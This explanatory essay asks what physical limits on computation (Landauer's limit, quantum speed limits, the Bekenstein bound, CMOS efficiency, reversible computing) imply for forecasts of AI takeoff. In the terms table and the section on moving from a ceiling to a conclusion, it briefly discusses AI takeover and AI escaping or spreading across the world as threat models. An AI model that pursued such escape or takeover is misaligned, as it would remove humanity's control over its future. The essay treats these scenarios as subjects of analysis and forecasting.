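# What physical and computational limits tell us about advanced AI

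## How an argument from physical limits works

Physical and computational limits are bounds on what any machine can do. Physicists derive some from laws of nature, such as the fact that no signal can travel faster than light and that a computer gives off heat when it erases information. Mathematicians and computer scientists derive others from theorems about what a program can compute and how many steps it needs. Because AI runs on computers, people who disagree about its future cite these limits. Some use them to argue that AI will level off or improve slowly. Others point out that physics leaves much room for improvement over today's machines.

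The more familiar way to forecast AI is to look for a precedent. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, the economist Matt Clancy (2026) examines a popular one that he thinks is misleading. Output per head in the UK grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652, and by 1850 the rate had settled at about 1.02%, some fifteen times higher. Some people argue that if growth could speed up that much once, AI could make it speed up tenfold now. Clancy responds that single years of growth at ten times the long-run average were fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began, and are much rarer today. An acceleration of the same size relative to ordinary year-to-year swings would take the richest economies to only about 2.8% a year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reason from history, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.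 They expect the effects of AI to take decades because those of electricity, computers and the internet did. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first central generating station and a visible gain in productivity.

An argument from physical limits starts with a law of physics. Whenever a computer erases one bit of information (a single 0 or 1), it releases a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit. At room temperature, this minimum is $2.85 \times 10^{-21}$ joules (Markov 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*). A machine that runs on one watt (one joule a second) can therefore erase at most about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits a second. Better software will not raise that number, so an AI on ordinary hardware with a fixed power supply has a cap on its growth, regardless of how the economy grew after the steam engine.

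Someone who thinks AI has no useful precedent can still accept the argument about heat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, criticized reasoning by resemblance in a 2008 post, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, arguing that two things that share one property need not share any other. He was objecting to the hope that a neural network would think because it looked like a brain. The economist Robin Hanson replied that noticing similarities is a great tool for understanding, and that someone with the right concepts may see a common cause behind a similarity that seems superficial to others. A later commenter said Yudkowsky's example had aged poorly, and it has, since today's AI consists of neural networks. But the heat argument doesn't depend on that kind of resemblance. It requires only that a brain, a steam engine and a superintelligent machine all be made of matter at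 some temperature.

Physical law can sometimes rule out a machine directly, as when a physicist rejects a perpetual-motion machine without examining its design. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a post on an online forum, finds no law that rules out self-improving AI in the same way, since evolution turned apes into humans with no intelligence to guide it. Arguments about AI therefore need more steps to get from a limit on some resource to a claim about what AI will do.

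### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, or limit | A value that a quantity cannot exceed if a stated law or theorem holds | The speed of light, about 300,000 km a second |
| Order of magnitude | A factor of ten | A million is three orders of magnitude more than a thousand |
| Slack | The distance between a ceiling and the value that exists now or that a scenario needs, usually in orders of magnitude | A device that runs at a thousandth of its ceiling has three orders of magnitude of slack |
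| FLOP | One arithmetic operation on a computer; FLOP/s means operations per second, FLOP/J operations per joule of energy | A chip that runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s performs nearly $10^{20}$ FLOP in a day |
| Effective compute | Computing power adjusted for better software | A program twice as efficient counts as twice the hardware |
| Takeoff | The period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it | A takeoff of a few months is fast, one of several decades slow |
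| Takeover | AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes | AI systems run the armies and power grids, and no government can switch them off |

Takeoff and takeover can each happen without the other. AI could far surpass human ability within months and stay obedient, or it could gain control gradually over decades.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that effective compute has been growing by about one order of magnitude a year. They multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, 2.5 times as much money spent on hardware, and software that needs a third as many operations for the same result. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten.

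### From a ceiling to a conclusion

Arguments from limits share a form, whichever law they start from:

1. A law or theorem gives a ceiling on a resource, such as energy, operations per second or information.
2. The resource converts into an ability, such as doing AI research or forecasting the behaviour of an opponent.
3. The person making the argument compares that ability with what some outcome needs, for instance a takeoff within a year.
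4. A conclusion about AI follows.

Consider the heat argument again, with invented figures where physics supplies none. A data centre that draws one gigawatt can erase at most $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ bits a second. Suppose its chips erase a thousand bits for each FLOP, which limits it to $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP/s. Suppose also that an AI which does a century of research in a year needs $10^{22}$ FLOP/s. The limit is about four and a half orders of magnitude above that, so it gives no reason to doubt the scenario. If the same AI needs $10^{30}$ FLOP/s, this data centre cannot run it. The thermodynamics is the same in both cases, so whether the heat limit rules out running the AI in this data centre depends on a guess about how much computing a century of research takes.

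Only the ceiling comes from physics or mathematics, and a physical ceiling often also depends on measured inputs, here the temperature and the power supply. How compute converts into ability is an empirical question. Genewein and colleagues consider it tractable to estimate from past trends how much compute there will be, but hard to say how that compute will translate into capabilities. Exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress if each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much compute, but exponential progress if ability rises in proportion to compute. For some kinds of work, more compute may not lead to more ability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that much recent progress has relied on training with tasks whose answers a program can check. Even with unlimited effective compute, a system trained this way might remain weak at tasks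 whose answers can't be scored cleanly.

What an outcome needs is an empirical question as well. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states the comparison as an inequality:

$$C_{\text{req}}[x(t), t] \le C_{\text{phys}}(t)$$

The left side is the compute that an AI of capability $x$ requires at time $t$, and the right side is the effective compute that the available infrastructure supports. Developers can deploy the capability only while the inequality holds. Estimates of both sides depend on assumptions that people often leave unstated.

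An outcome that requires more than a physical limit allows cannot happen, but if it requires less, whether it happens depends on other factors. So anyone who predicts very powerful AI on the grounds that physics leaves room for it must also give a reason to think that engineers, or AI systems themselves, can get anywhere near the limit.

Real arguments tend to be more compressed than this. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the chains of reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records two speakers who argue from physical and infrastructural constraints against a fast takeover. They argue that these constraints prevent human-level AI from spreading or escaping across the world quickly, and that without a fast takeoff society has time to observe, debate and respond. The laws of physics don't settle how slow the spread would have to be or how much time society needs, which are empirical questions.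 Roman Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes a similarly short argument from the computer scientist Toby Walsh: "There are many fundamental limits within the universe". The paper lists bounds on speed, communication and energy consumption. Each is a ceiling that still needs a conversion and a comparison before it bears on AI.

### How much and how fast

Landauer's limit caps the total number of bits a computer can erase if its energy is fixed, and the rate at which it can erase them if its power is fixed. At room temperature, a computer with a one-joule battery can erase at most about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits, while one with a one-watt supply can erase at most that many every second. Other limits cap rates directly. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd shows that a computer with energy $E$ can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations a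 second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, the limit is about $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second.

The distinction matters more for an AI's capability than for the amount of computing. Ord separates a ceiling on capability from a limit on how fast it can rise. A ceiling flattens the growth curve into a horizontal line. A maximum gain per year bends the curve towards a straight slope, and a maximum percentage gain per year bends it towards an exponential. Suppose the ceiling is a thousand times the present level. An AI whose capability doubles every year reaches it in about ten years, and one whose capability doubles every month reaches it in about ten months. Governments would have time to pass laws in the first case but hardly any in the second, even though the ceiling is the same.

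The post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* concludes that self-improvement would be laborious, partly because somebody has to fabricate the extra chips. One reader agreed that limits exist and that takeoff would probably take longer than one second, but objected that nothing in the post ruled out a one-second takeoff.

A ceiling on FLOP/s also doesn't limit the part of effective compute that comes from better software. According to figures from Genewein and colleagues, cheaper hardware and higher spending together multiply physical computing power by 3.75 each year, which would use up three orders of magnitude of slack in a little over five years. Over the same period, better software would multiply effective compute by about another 300, and software could keep improving after hardware stopped.

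### Laws, conjectures and present engineering

Some limits on computing follow from established physics or mathematics. Landauer's limit comes from thermodynamics, and Markov reports that experimenters confirmed it in 2012. It applies to erasing information, so it does not constrain a computer that erases none. Alan Turing's theorem on the halting problem shows that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. The theorem rules out a method that works in all cases, but software developers can still judge particular programs when they review each other's code.

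A conjecture gives weaker support, even if many experts believe it. The DeepMind report lists both the speed of light and P versus NP among the limits on superintelligence. P versus NP is the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it.

Events in October 2026 showed how such a ceiling can fall. In the problem called 3-SAT, a computer must set $n$ true-or-false variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which involves at most three of them. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, held that no method gets below $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps for some fixed $\varepsilon$ greater than zero. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it. Then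 OpenAI and Anthropic released algorithms that need only

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, worked out the damage and found it small. An older and weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, survives the new algorithms, and many of the old results follow from it with a tiny loss in the exponent. The practical effect is smaller still. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables. The observable universe has something like $2^{266}$ atoms.

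So an argument that started from the hypothesis lost its premise in October, although the problems stayed as hard as before at any size a computer could store. Other conjectures were disproved within the same few weeks, including one about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that computer scientists need lower bounds that don't depend on any hypothesis.

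Present engineering sets a third kind of ceiling. An industry roadmap once forecast processors running at 10 gigahertz, or ten billion cycles a second. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz chip because it needed awkward cooling, and *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) describes consumer processors as frozen at around 3 to 4 gigahertz. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, so computing power kept growing after clock speeds stopped rising.

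Sometimes engineers get past the obstacle itself. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a standard optics formula gives the smallest spot a lens can focus that light to. For the 193-nanometre lasers in use, that is about 69 nanometres, which seemed to rule out finer features. Engineers learned to distort the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape, and by the time Markov wrote they had reached 14 nanometres with the same light. The formula correctly gives the smallest spot, but printed features can be smaller than that.

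Electric power, cooling, networks and buildings are also engineering limits. They expand only as fast as they can be built, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* warns that they may hold AI back well before any fundamental limit on computing matters.

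## The ultimate limits on speed and memory

A computer has to change its physical state to perform an operation, and quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything can change. Two quantum states are distinct if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system needs a minimum time $\tau$ to reach a distinct state. The minimum depends only on the system's average energy $E$, counted from the lowest energy it can have:

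$$\tau \ge \frac{h}{4E} = \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E}$$

Here $h$ is Planck's constant, about $6.6 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds, and $\hbar$ is $h$ divided by $2\pi$. Doubling the energy halves the minimum time.

### Why energy limits speed

A quantum state with one exact energy never changes in a way a measurement could detect. Its phase turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to the energy. A detectable change requires a mixture of energies, whose phases turn at different rates. The simplest case is an equal mixture of zero energy and $2E$, which averages $E$. After a time $h/4E$, one phase has gained half a turn on the other and the system is in a distinct state. After another $h/4E$, it returns to its original state.

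No other mixture is faster. If a share $p_n$ of the mixture has energy $E_n$, the overlap between the starting state and the state at time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \sum_n p_n e^{-iE_n t/\hbar}$$

and the two states are distinct when $S$ is zero. The inequality $\cos x \ge 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}(x + \sin x)$, which holds for every $x \ge 0$, gives

$$\text{Re}\,S \ge 1 - \frac{4Et}{h} + \frac{2}{\pi}\,\text{Im}\,S$$

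When $S$ is zero, so are its real and imaginary parts. That leaves $0 \ge 1 - 4Et/h$, so $t$ is at least $h/4E$.

A similar formula from 1945 used the spread of a system's energy instead of the average. It put no limit on the speed of a machine with a fixed energy budget, because the spread can be arbitrarily large while the average stays the same.

A system can flip back and forth between two states at most $4E/h$ times a second. Margolus and Levitin show that a system moving through a long sequence of states, all distinct from one another, can go only half as fast. At that slower rate, each extra joule of energy lets a computer perform at most $3 \times 10^{33}$ more operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then runs proportionally slower.

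### Bremermann's older limit

The mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed a limit of this kind in 1962. He combined Einstein's $E = mc^2$ with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and arrived at $mc^2/h$, or about $1.36 \times 10^{50}$ bits a second for each kilogram. That is a quarter of the maximum rate at which a kilogram can flip between two states, according to the Margolus–Levitin theorem. However, *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* describes Bremermann's limit as one on how many bits a channel can carry, whereas the later theorem limits how fast a system can change state.

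According to *Quantum speed limits* (2017), physicists largely dispute Bremermann's use of the uncertainty relation between energy and time to derive his limit. *Black holes and information theory* notes that other derivations lead to the same kind of bound, which it calls "rather lax".

Cryptographers still find Bremermann's limit useful. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at this limit, would process about $10^{75}$ bits a second. If it could test one key for each bit, it would get through every 256-bit key in about two minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take around $10^{72}$ years. Even a very high limit on speed can therefore rule out a search when the work doubles with each added bit. No AI will break a 512-bit cipher by trying the keys one at a time, though it might find a flaw in the cipher that makes the search unnecessary.

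### How much information fits in a box

Memory has a ceiling of its own. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a maximum for the entropy of matter with energy $E$ inside a region of radius $R$. Entropy, converted into bits, is the amount of information needed to specify the exact microscopic state of something. In bits, the Bekenstein bound is

$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Bekenstein was trying to protect the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids total entropy from falling. If a small, light box could hold unlimited entropy, someone could drop it into a black hole and destroy more entropy than the black hole gained. For one kilogram in a sphere of one litre, the bound comes to about $1.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits.

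Bekenstein's terms were ambiguous, and physicists argued about the bound until Horacio Casini proved a precise version. This version concerns how well someone confined to a region can tell matter there from empty space. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the broader reading, that the bound limits all information carried by matter, "folklore rather than established fact". They found an exception in zero-bits, a weak form of quantum information useful for identifying states. If the receiver is confined to a region but the sender is not, the receiver can get more zero-bits than the bound would allow. When they confined the sender too, the bound held again. A computer writes and reads its memory within the same region, which is closer to the case where both are confined.

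### The ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd applied these ideas to what he called the ultimate laptop, a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass becomes usable energy, $E = mc^2$ is about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules. The two-state rate $4E/h$, which Lloyd writes as $2E/\pi\hbar$, is then the $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second given earlier. Operations that step through many distinct states would run at half that speed.

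Lloyd estimated the memory limit from the number of states the energy could take in a litre, rather than from the Bekenstein bound. He treated the energy as hot light, which at that energy and volume has a temperature $T$ of about $5.9 \times 10^8$ kelvin. Its entropy is $4E/3T$, which converts to $2.1 \times 10^{31}$ bits, eleven orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein bound. Other kinds of particle would add a little, but even ten thousand times as many kinds would raise the estimate only tenfold.

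The resulting machine is a ball of plasma at more than half a billion degrees. It holds as much energy as about 21 megatons of TNT, and its radiation would push outwards with roughly a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun, so no solid container could hold it. Nobody knows how to make it. Nuclear fusion turns less than one per cent of its fuel's mass into energy, and total conversion would take antimatter or an evaporating black hole. The calculation also assumes that someone could set every particle to an exact starting state and shield the plasma from all outside disturbance. Such control is so difficult that engineers keep real quantum computers cold and at low energy.

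Error correction further limits the laptop's speed, because erasing the bits that record an error releases heat. The laptop can get rid of this heat only by radiating it from its surface. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would have to take in useful energy and give off heat at about $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. At that rate it would replace its entire energy content in less than a nanosecond. He concludes that such a computer would have to run below the maximum speed.

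Compressing the kilogram into a black hole about $10^{-27}$ metres in radius leaves the speed unchanged but cuts the memory to $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ bits, the Bekenstein bound for an object of that size. The hole would evaporate in about $10^{-19}$ seconds, after about $10^{32}$ operations. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) conclude that programming such a computer may be physically intractable, because correcting the errors would take more memory than the hole has.

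### What later work changed

The constants in the formulas have not changed since 2000. *100 ± Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (Conlon, Shajilal and colleagues, 2026), a centenary review of the uncertainty principle, restates the Margolus–Levitin theorem and Lloyd's bound with the original numbers. Physicists have also extended the theorem to states that are only partly distinct and to systems whose exact state is uncertain.

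Sönnerborn (2025), in *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit*, proves that a system can reach this limit only if it occupies just two energy levels. A single bit flipping back and forth can reach it, but a complicated machine, taken as a whole, cannot. The theorem doesn't generally apply when outside equipment varies the forces on a system over time, as a quantum computer's controls do, unless one counts the controls and their energy as part of the machine.

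A more serious challenge is to the step from states to operations. The theorem limits how many distinct states a machine can pass through each second. Lloyd's figure for operations follows only if every operation takes some part of the machine to a new distinct state. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed a system in which this is false.

A counter in the design tracks how many operations are complete. Unlike an ordinary computer's counter, which holds one number at a time, Jordan's is in a quantum superposition spread over about as many numbers as the program has operations, say a million. One more operation barely shifts the spread, so the new state overlaps almost completely with the old one. However long the program is, it passes through only about three distinct states. Idle steps at both ends ensure that no work is done in advance and that nearly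 all the work is finished when someone reads the result.

The number of operations per second for each joule can therefore grow without limit as programs get longer. The operations don't speed up unless the forces between the machine's parts get stronger, and Jordan leaves open whether the design could survive noise. He doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed, but deriving a ceiling on speed requires some assumption besides limited energy, such as a maximum density of bits and a maximum speed for signals. The figure of $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ is thus a limit for machines that work the way Lloyd assumed, not for every machine that quantum mechanics permits.

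The spacing of atoms and the speed of light limit how fast ordinary solid matter can compute. Suppose each atom stores one bit. Light takes nearly $10^{-18}$ seconds to travel between neighbouring atoms, so no pair of neighbours can interact much more than $10^{18}$ times a second. A kilogram contains around $10^{25}$ atoms, which puts the limit near $10^{43}$ operations a second. Lloyd had estimated about $10^{40}$ for ordinary matter, from the strength of the electric forces between nuclei and electrons.

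### How far away today's machines are

A leading AI chip in 2026 performs about $10^{16}$ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. A cluster of 300,000 such chips has a peak of about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

| Machine | Operations a second | Slack below the ultimate laptop |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | $10^{16}$ | 35 orders of magnitude |
| Cluster of 300,000 chips | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | 29 orders of magnitude |
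| One kilogram of ordinary matter, one bit per atom | $10^{40}$ | 11 orders of magnitude |

The comparison is rough because the machines' speeds are measured in different operations and their masses differ. One FLOP takes hundreds or thousands of single-bit operations, so counting those instead would reduce the slack by up to three orders of magnitude. But the cluster weighs far more than a kilogram. If its hardware weighs three thousand tonnes, the limit for that mass is more than six orders of magnitude higher, which increases the slack to about 36 orders of magnitude.

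Most of the gap exists because a chip leaves nearly all its energy in the mass of its atoms. A chip that draws a kilowatt and runs at two billion cycles a second uses $5 \times 10^{-7}$ joules per cycle. Even with only that energy, the theorem would allow about $3 \times 10^{27}$ operations a second, some eleven orders of magnitude more than the chip performs. Much of this remaining gap exists because a chip moves huge numbers of electrons to do what a single particle could do in principle.

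Memory is closer to its limit than speed is. A chip with a few hundred gigabytes holds about $10^{12}$ bits, nineteen orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop and thirteen below one bit per atom. Lloyd thought the memory limit might be the easier one to approach, since experimenters had already stored bits on single atoms. But at $10^{12}$ bits a second, reading even $10^{23}$ bits from such a memory would take thousands of years.

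Reilly and Lloyd argue from these limits that the path to artificial general intelligence lies in new kinds of computing and not in scaling up present designs. They compare the megawatts used to train a large language model with the 20 watts used by a brain. The limits don't support their conclusion. Present computers operate far below the limits, so more efficient machines are physically possible, but this doesn't show that inefficient ones will stop improving. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets the power used to train a model, which developers can then copy and run many times, against the power used to run one brain.

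Heat would stop a machine made of ordinary matter long before it reached the limits on speed. Suppose a kilogram performed $10^{40}$ operations a second and erased one bit for every ten billion operations. By Landauer's limit, it would give off almost three gigawatts of heat at room temperature, about as much as the electrical output of three large nuclear reactors.

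## The heat cost of computing

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out why erasing information must release heat. Consider a memory that stores one bit as the position of a single particle in a box, where left means 0 and right means 1. Erasing the bit means running a procedure that leaves the particle on the left wherever it started. Beforehand it could have been on either side, so the memory had an entropy of $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. Afterwards there is only one possibility, and that entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory lost. Surroundings at temperature $T$ gain entropy $Q/T$ when they absorb heat $Q$, and therefore

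$$Q \ge kT \ln 2$$

At 300 kelvin this comes to the roughly $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules given earlier, or at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ erasures per joule.

A piston could do the erasing. Take out the wall between the two halves of the box and let the piston push the particle slowly into the left half. When the particle has a volume $v$ to move in, it exerts an average pressure of $kT/v$, so squeezing it from the full volume $V$ to half of that takes work

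$$\int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT \ln 2$$

The particle moves no faster afterwards, so all the work has gone into the surroundings as heat. Cooling the computer doesn't avoid the limit. A colder memory releases less heat per erasure, but a refrigerator needs energy to pump that heat into a warm room. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the total is still $kT \ln 2$, where $T$ is the room's temperature.

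### Laboratory tests

Nobody tested the limit directly for half a century, because the heat from one bit is so small. Antoine Bérut and colleagues did so in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the experiment in detail. A laser held a microscopic bead in water that could rest in either of two neighbouring wells, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. They used the bead's recorded path to calculate the heat released. Fast erasures released more heat than the limit, and the average levelled off at $kT \ln 2$ as the cycles got longer.

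Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) write in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* that the first test erased the bit only partially. They replaced the laser wells with electric forces that a computer adjusted as it tracked the bead, which gave them finer control. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports that they achieved complete erasure and reached the limit. Other groups have since tested the limit on nanomagnets, a single atom and superconducting circuits.

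In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese company NTT tested an ordinary type of computer memory. They erased bits in a silicon DRAM cell, which stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and counted the electrons one by one. The heat always exceeded Landauer's limit, even when the erasure had effectively unlimited time, and the efficiency fell as the error rate fell. A capacitor at a given voltage has only one resting level of charge, unlike a bead that can rest in either of two wells. A stored 0 or 1 is therefore like a ball held partway up a slope, and its energy turns to heat when it rolls back, however slowly. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same constraint in most modern electronics, because nearly all of them are made of transistors and capacitors.

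### From bits to FLOP per joule

Landauer's limit counts erased bits, so a limit on arithmetic requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one turns 16 bits into 8, and so discards eight. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds up to ten:

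$$\frac{3.5 \times 10^{20} \text{ erasures per joule}}{10 \text{ erasures per FLOP}} = 3.5 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP/J}$$

A 2026 chip that performs $10^{16}$ FLOP/s on a kilowatt gets about $10^{13}$ FLOP/J, which is also Forethought's figure for early 2025. That leaves room to improve efficiency by about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Ten erasures is a low guess, since a real multiplier discards bits at many points inside the circuit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that even a highly optimized chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a tenth of them switch each time and each switch erases one bit, each operation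 erases about 15,000 bits.

| Bits erased per FLOP | Ceiling | Slack above a 2026 chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/J | 7.5 orders of magnitude |
| 10 | $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/J | 6.5 orders of magnitude |
| 100 | $3.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/J | 5.5 orders of magnitude |
| 1,000 | $3.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/J | 4.5 orders of magnitude |
| 10,000 | $3.5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/J | 3.5 orders of magnitude |

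So the ceiling in FLOP/J is much less certain than the ceiling in bits, and three of those orders of magnitude depend on how engineers design a multiplier.

The amount AI learns per joule is even further from the limit. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring how many bits of structure a system learns per joule. As an example, they compare two language models from the same family, one with 410 million adjustable parameters and one with a billion. The larger model predicts text better and would compress a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into about $4.5 \times 10^8$ fewer bits, but training it took about $4.4 \times 10^9$ more joules. The gain is roughly a tenth of a bit per joule, compared with a Landauer scale of $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits per joule.

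The ratio depends on conventions, such as how much text is compressed and whether the joules include cooling. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore treat the limit as a distant reference point and think the ratio is more useful for comparing systems measured in the same way. They also point out that heavier training brings diminishing gains per joule because of the algorithms and engineering. A slowdown in AI progress therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is running into thermodynamic limits.

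### The ceiling for present transistors

Nearly all computer chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which has a lower ceiling than Landauer's. Ho and colleagues estimate it by adding the heat from switching transistors to the heat from charging the wires between them:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

The first term is the heat per switch, $Q_S$, times the number of switches per FLOP, $N_T$. In the second term, $C_L$ is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), $L$ is the average length of a wire, $N$ is the number of wires charged per FLOP and $V$ is the voltage. Each quantity has a plausible range. For example, a switch must dissipate perhaps ten to a hundred times Landauer's limit to be reliable, and the voltage might fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a typical ceiling of $4.7 \times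 10^{15}$ FLOP/J for 4-bit operations, uncertain by about a factor of five either way.

The H100 gets about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/J with 16-bit numbers. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, which puts the CMOS limit for 16-bit operations at $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/J, 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, chips would reach that limit in about 21 years. The 2026 chip gets $10^{13}$ FLOP/J, and if those are 4-bit operations, its efficiency could improve about 470-fold. The newer chip appears to have more room for improvement because halving the precision only about doubles a real chip's speed, whereas the calculation assumes it cuts the energy per operation to a quarter.

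Wires and memory account for much of the energy used in computing. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one bit from DRAM takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic. Chip designers reduce the energy used for fetching by using each number they fetch in many operations.

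Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has stayed at about 2 picofarads since at least 2007. Charging that wire to 0.7 volts takes about half a picojoule, or some 170 million times Landauer's limit. Shrinking the chip shortens the wires but also packs in more of them. Engineers could space the wires further apart or surround them with better insulators, but Ho and colleagues expect these changes to bring at most a tenfold gain.

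### Computing without erasing

A computer that erased nothing would not be subject to Landauer's limit, but ordinary logic gates erase information constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the output doesn't show which. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the first two, which are unchanged, and running the gate again restores the original state. Edward Fredkin designed another reversible gate, which swaps two bits if a third is 1.

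A long program made of such gates would fill its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would produce heat again. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, solved this in 1973. His method runs the program forwards and keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards until the working memory is blank again, leaving only the input and the answer. Michael Frank's *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that supports the idea. When researchers moved charge through a resistor without erasing any known information, the heat was far below $kT \ln 2$.

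Takahashi and Hayashi show that a machine given all the blank memory it needs can store any amount of information while releasing almost no heat. Once the machine has to reuse its memory, clearing each bit releases at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat.

Bennett's method also takes more steps. To save memory, a program can keep only a few checkpoints (copies of its complete state) and recompute the rest when it needs them. According to *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026), a program with $S$ checkpoints can advance at most $2^{S-1}$ stages without erasing anything, and each extra checkpoint doubles that distance but nearly triples the work. With eleven checkpoints, it can advance 1,024 stages, which takes 59,049 moves using Bennett's procedure.

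Thumann and Soloveichik find that the lowest-energy schedule often includes some erasing. Suppose a reversible move takes one unit of energy, erasing a checkpoint takes eight, and there is room for four checkpoints. The best schedule for a long program then repeats a block of nine reversible moves and one erasure, which advances the program four stages for 17 units. Erasing every old checkpoint would take 36 units to advance as far. If erasing takes less energy than a reversible move, the program should never run backwards.

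The hardware has to be slow as well. An ordinary chip connects a wire to a fixed voltage and loses $\frac{1}{2}CV^2$ as heat, however small the wire's resistance. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually, over a time $t$ much longer than the circuit's natural charging time $RC$ (resistance times capacitance), and loses only about

$$\frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2$$

An adiabatic circuit charges gradually over a time $t$, then returns most of the charge to the power supply. Doubling $t$ halves the heat. But the charge can flow back only if the circuit also undoes its computation, a requirement that *RENESIS* (2026), a design tool for such circuits, takes into account. In these circuits, a step that discards information wastes the full switching energy, far more than Landauer's minimum.

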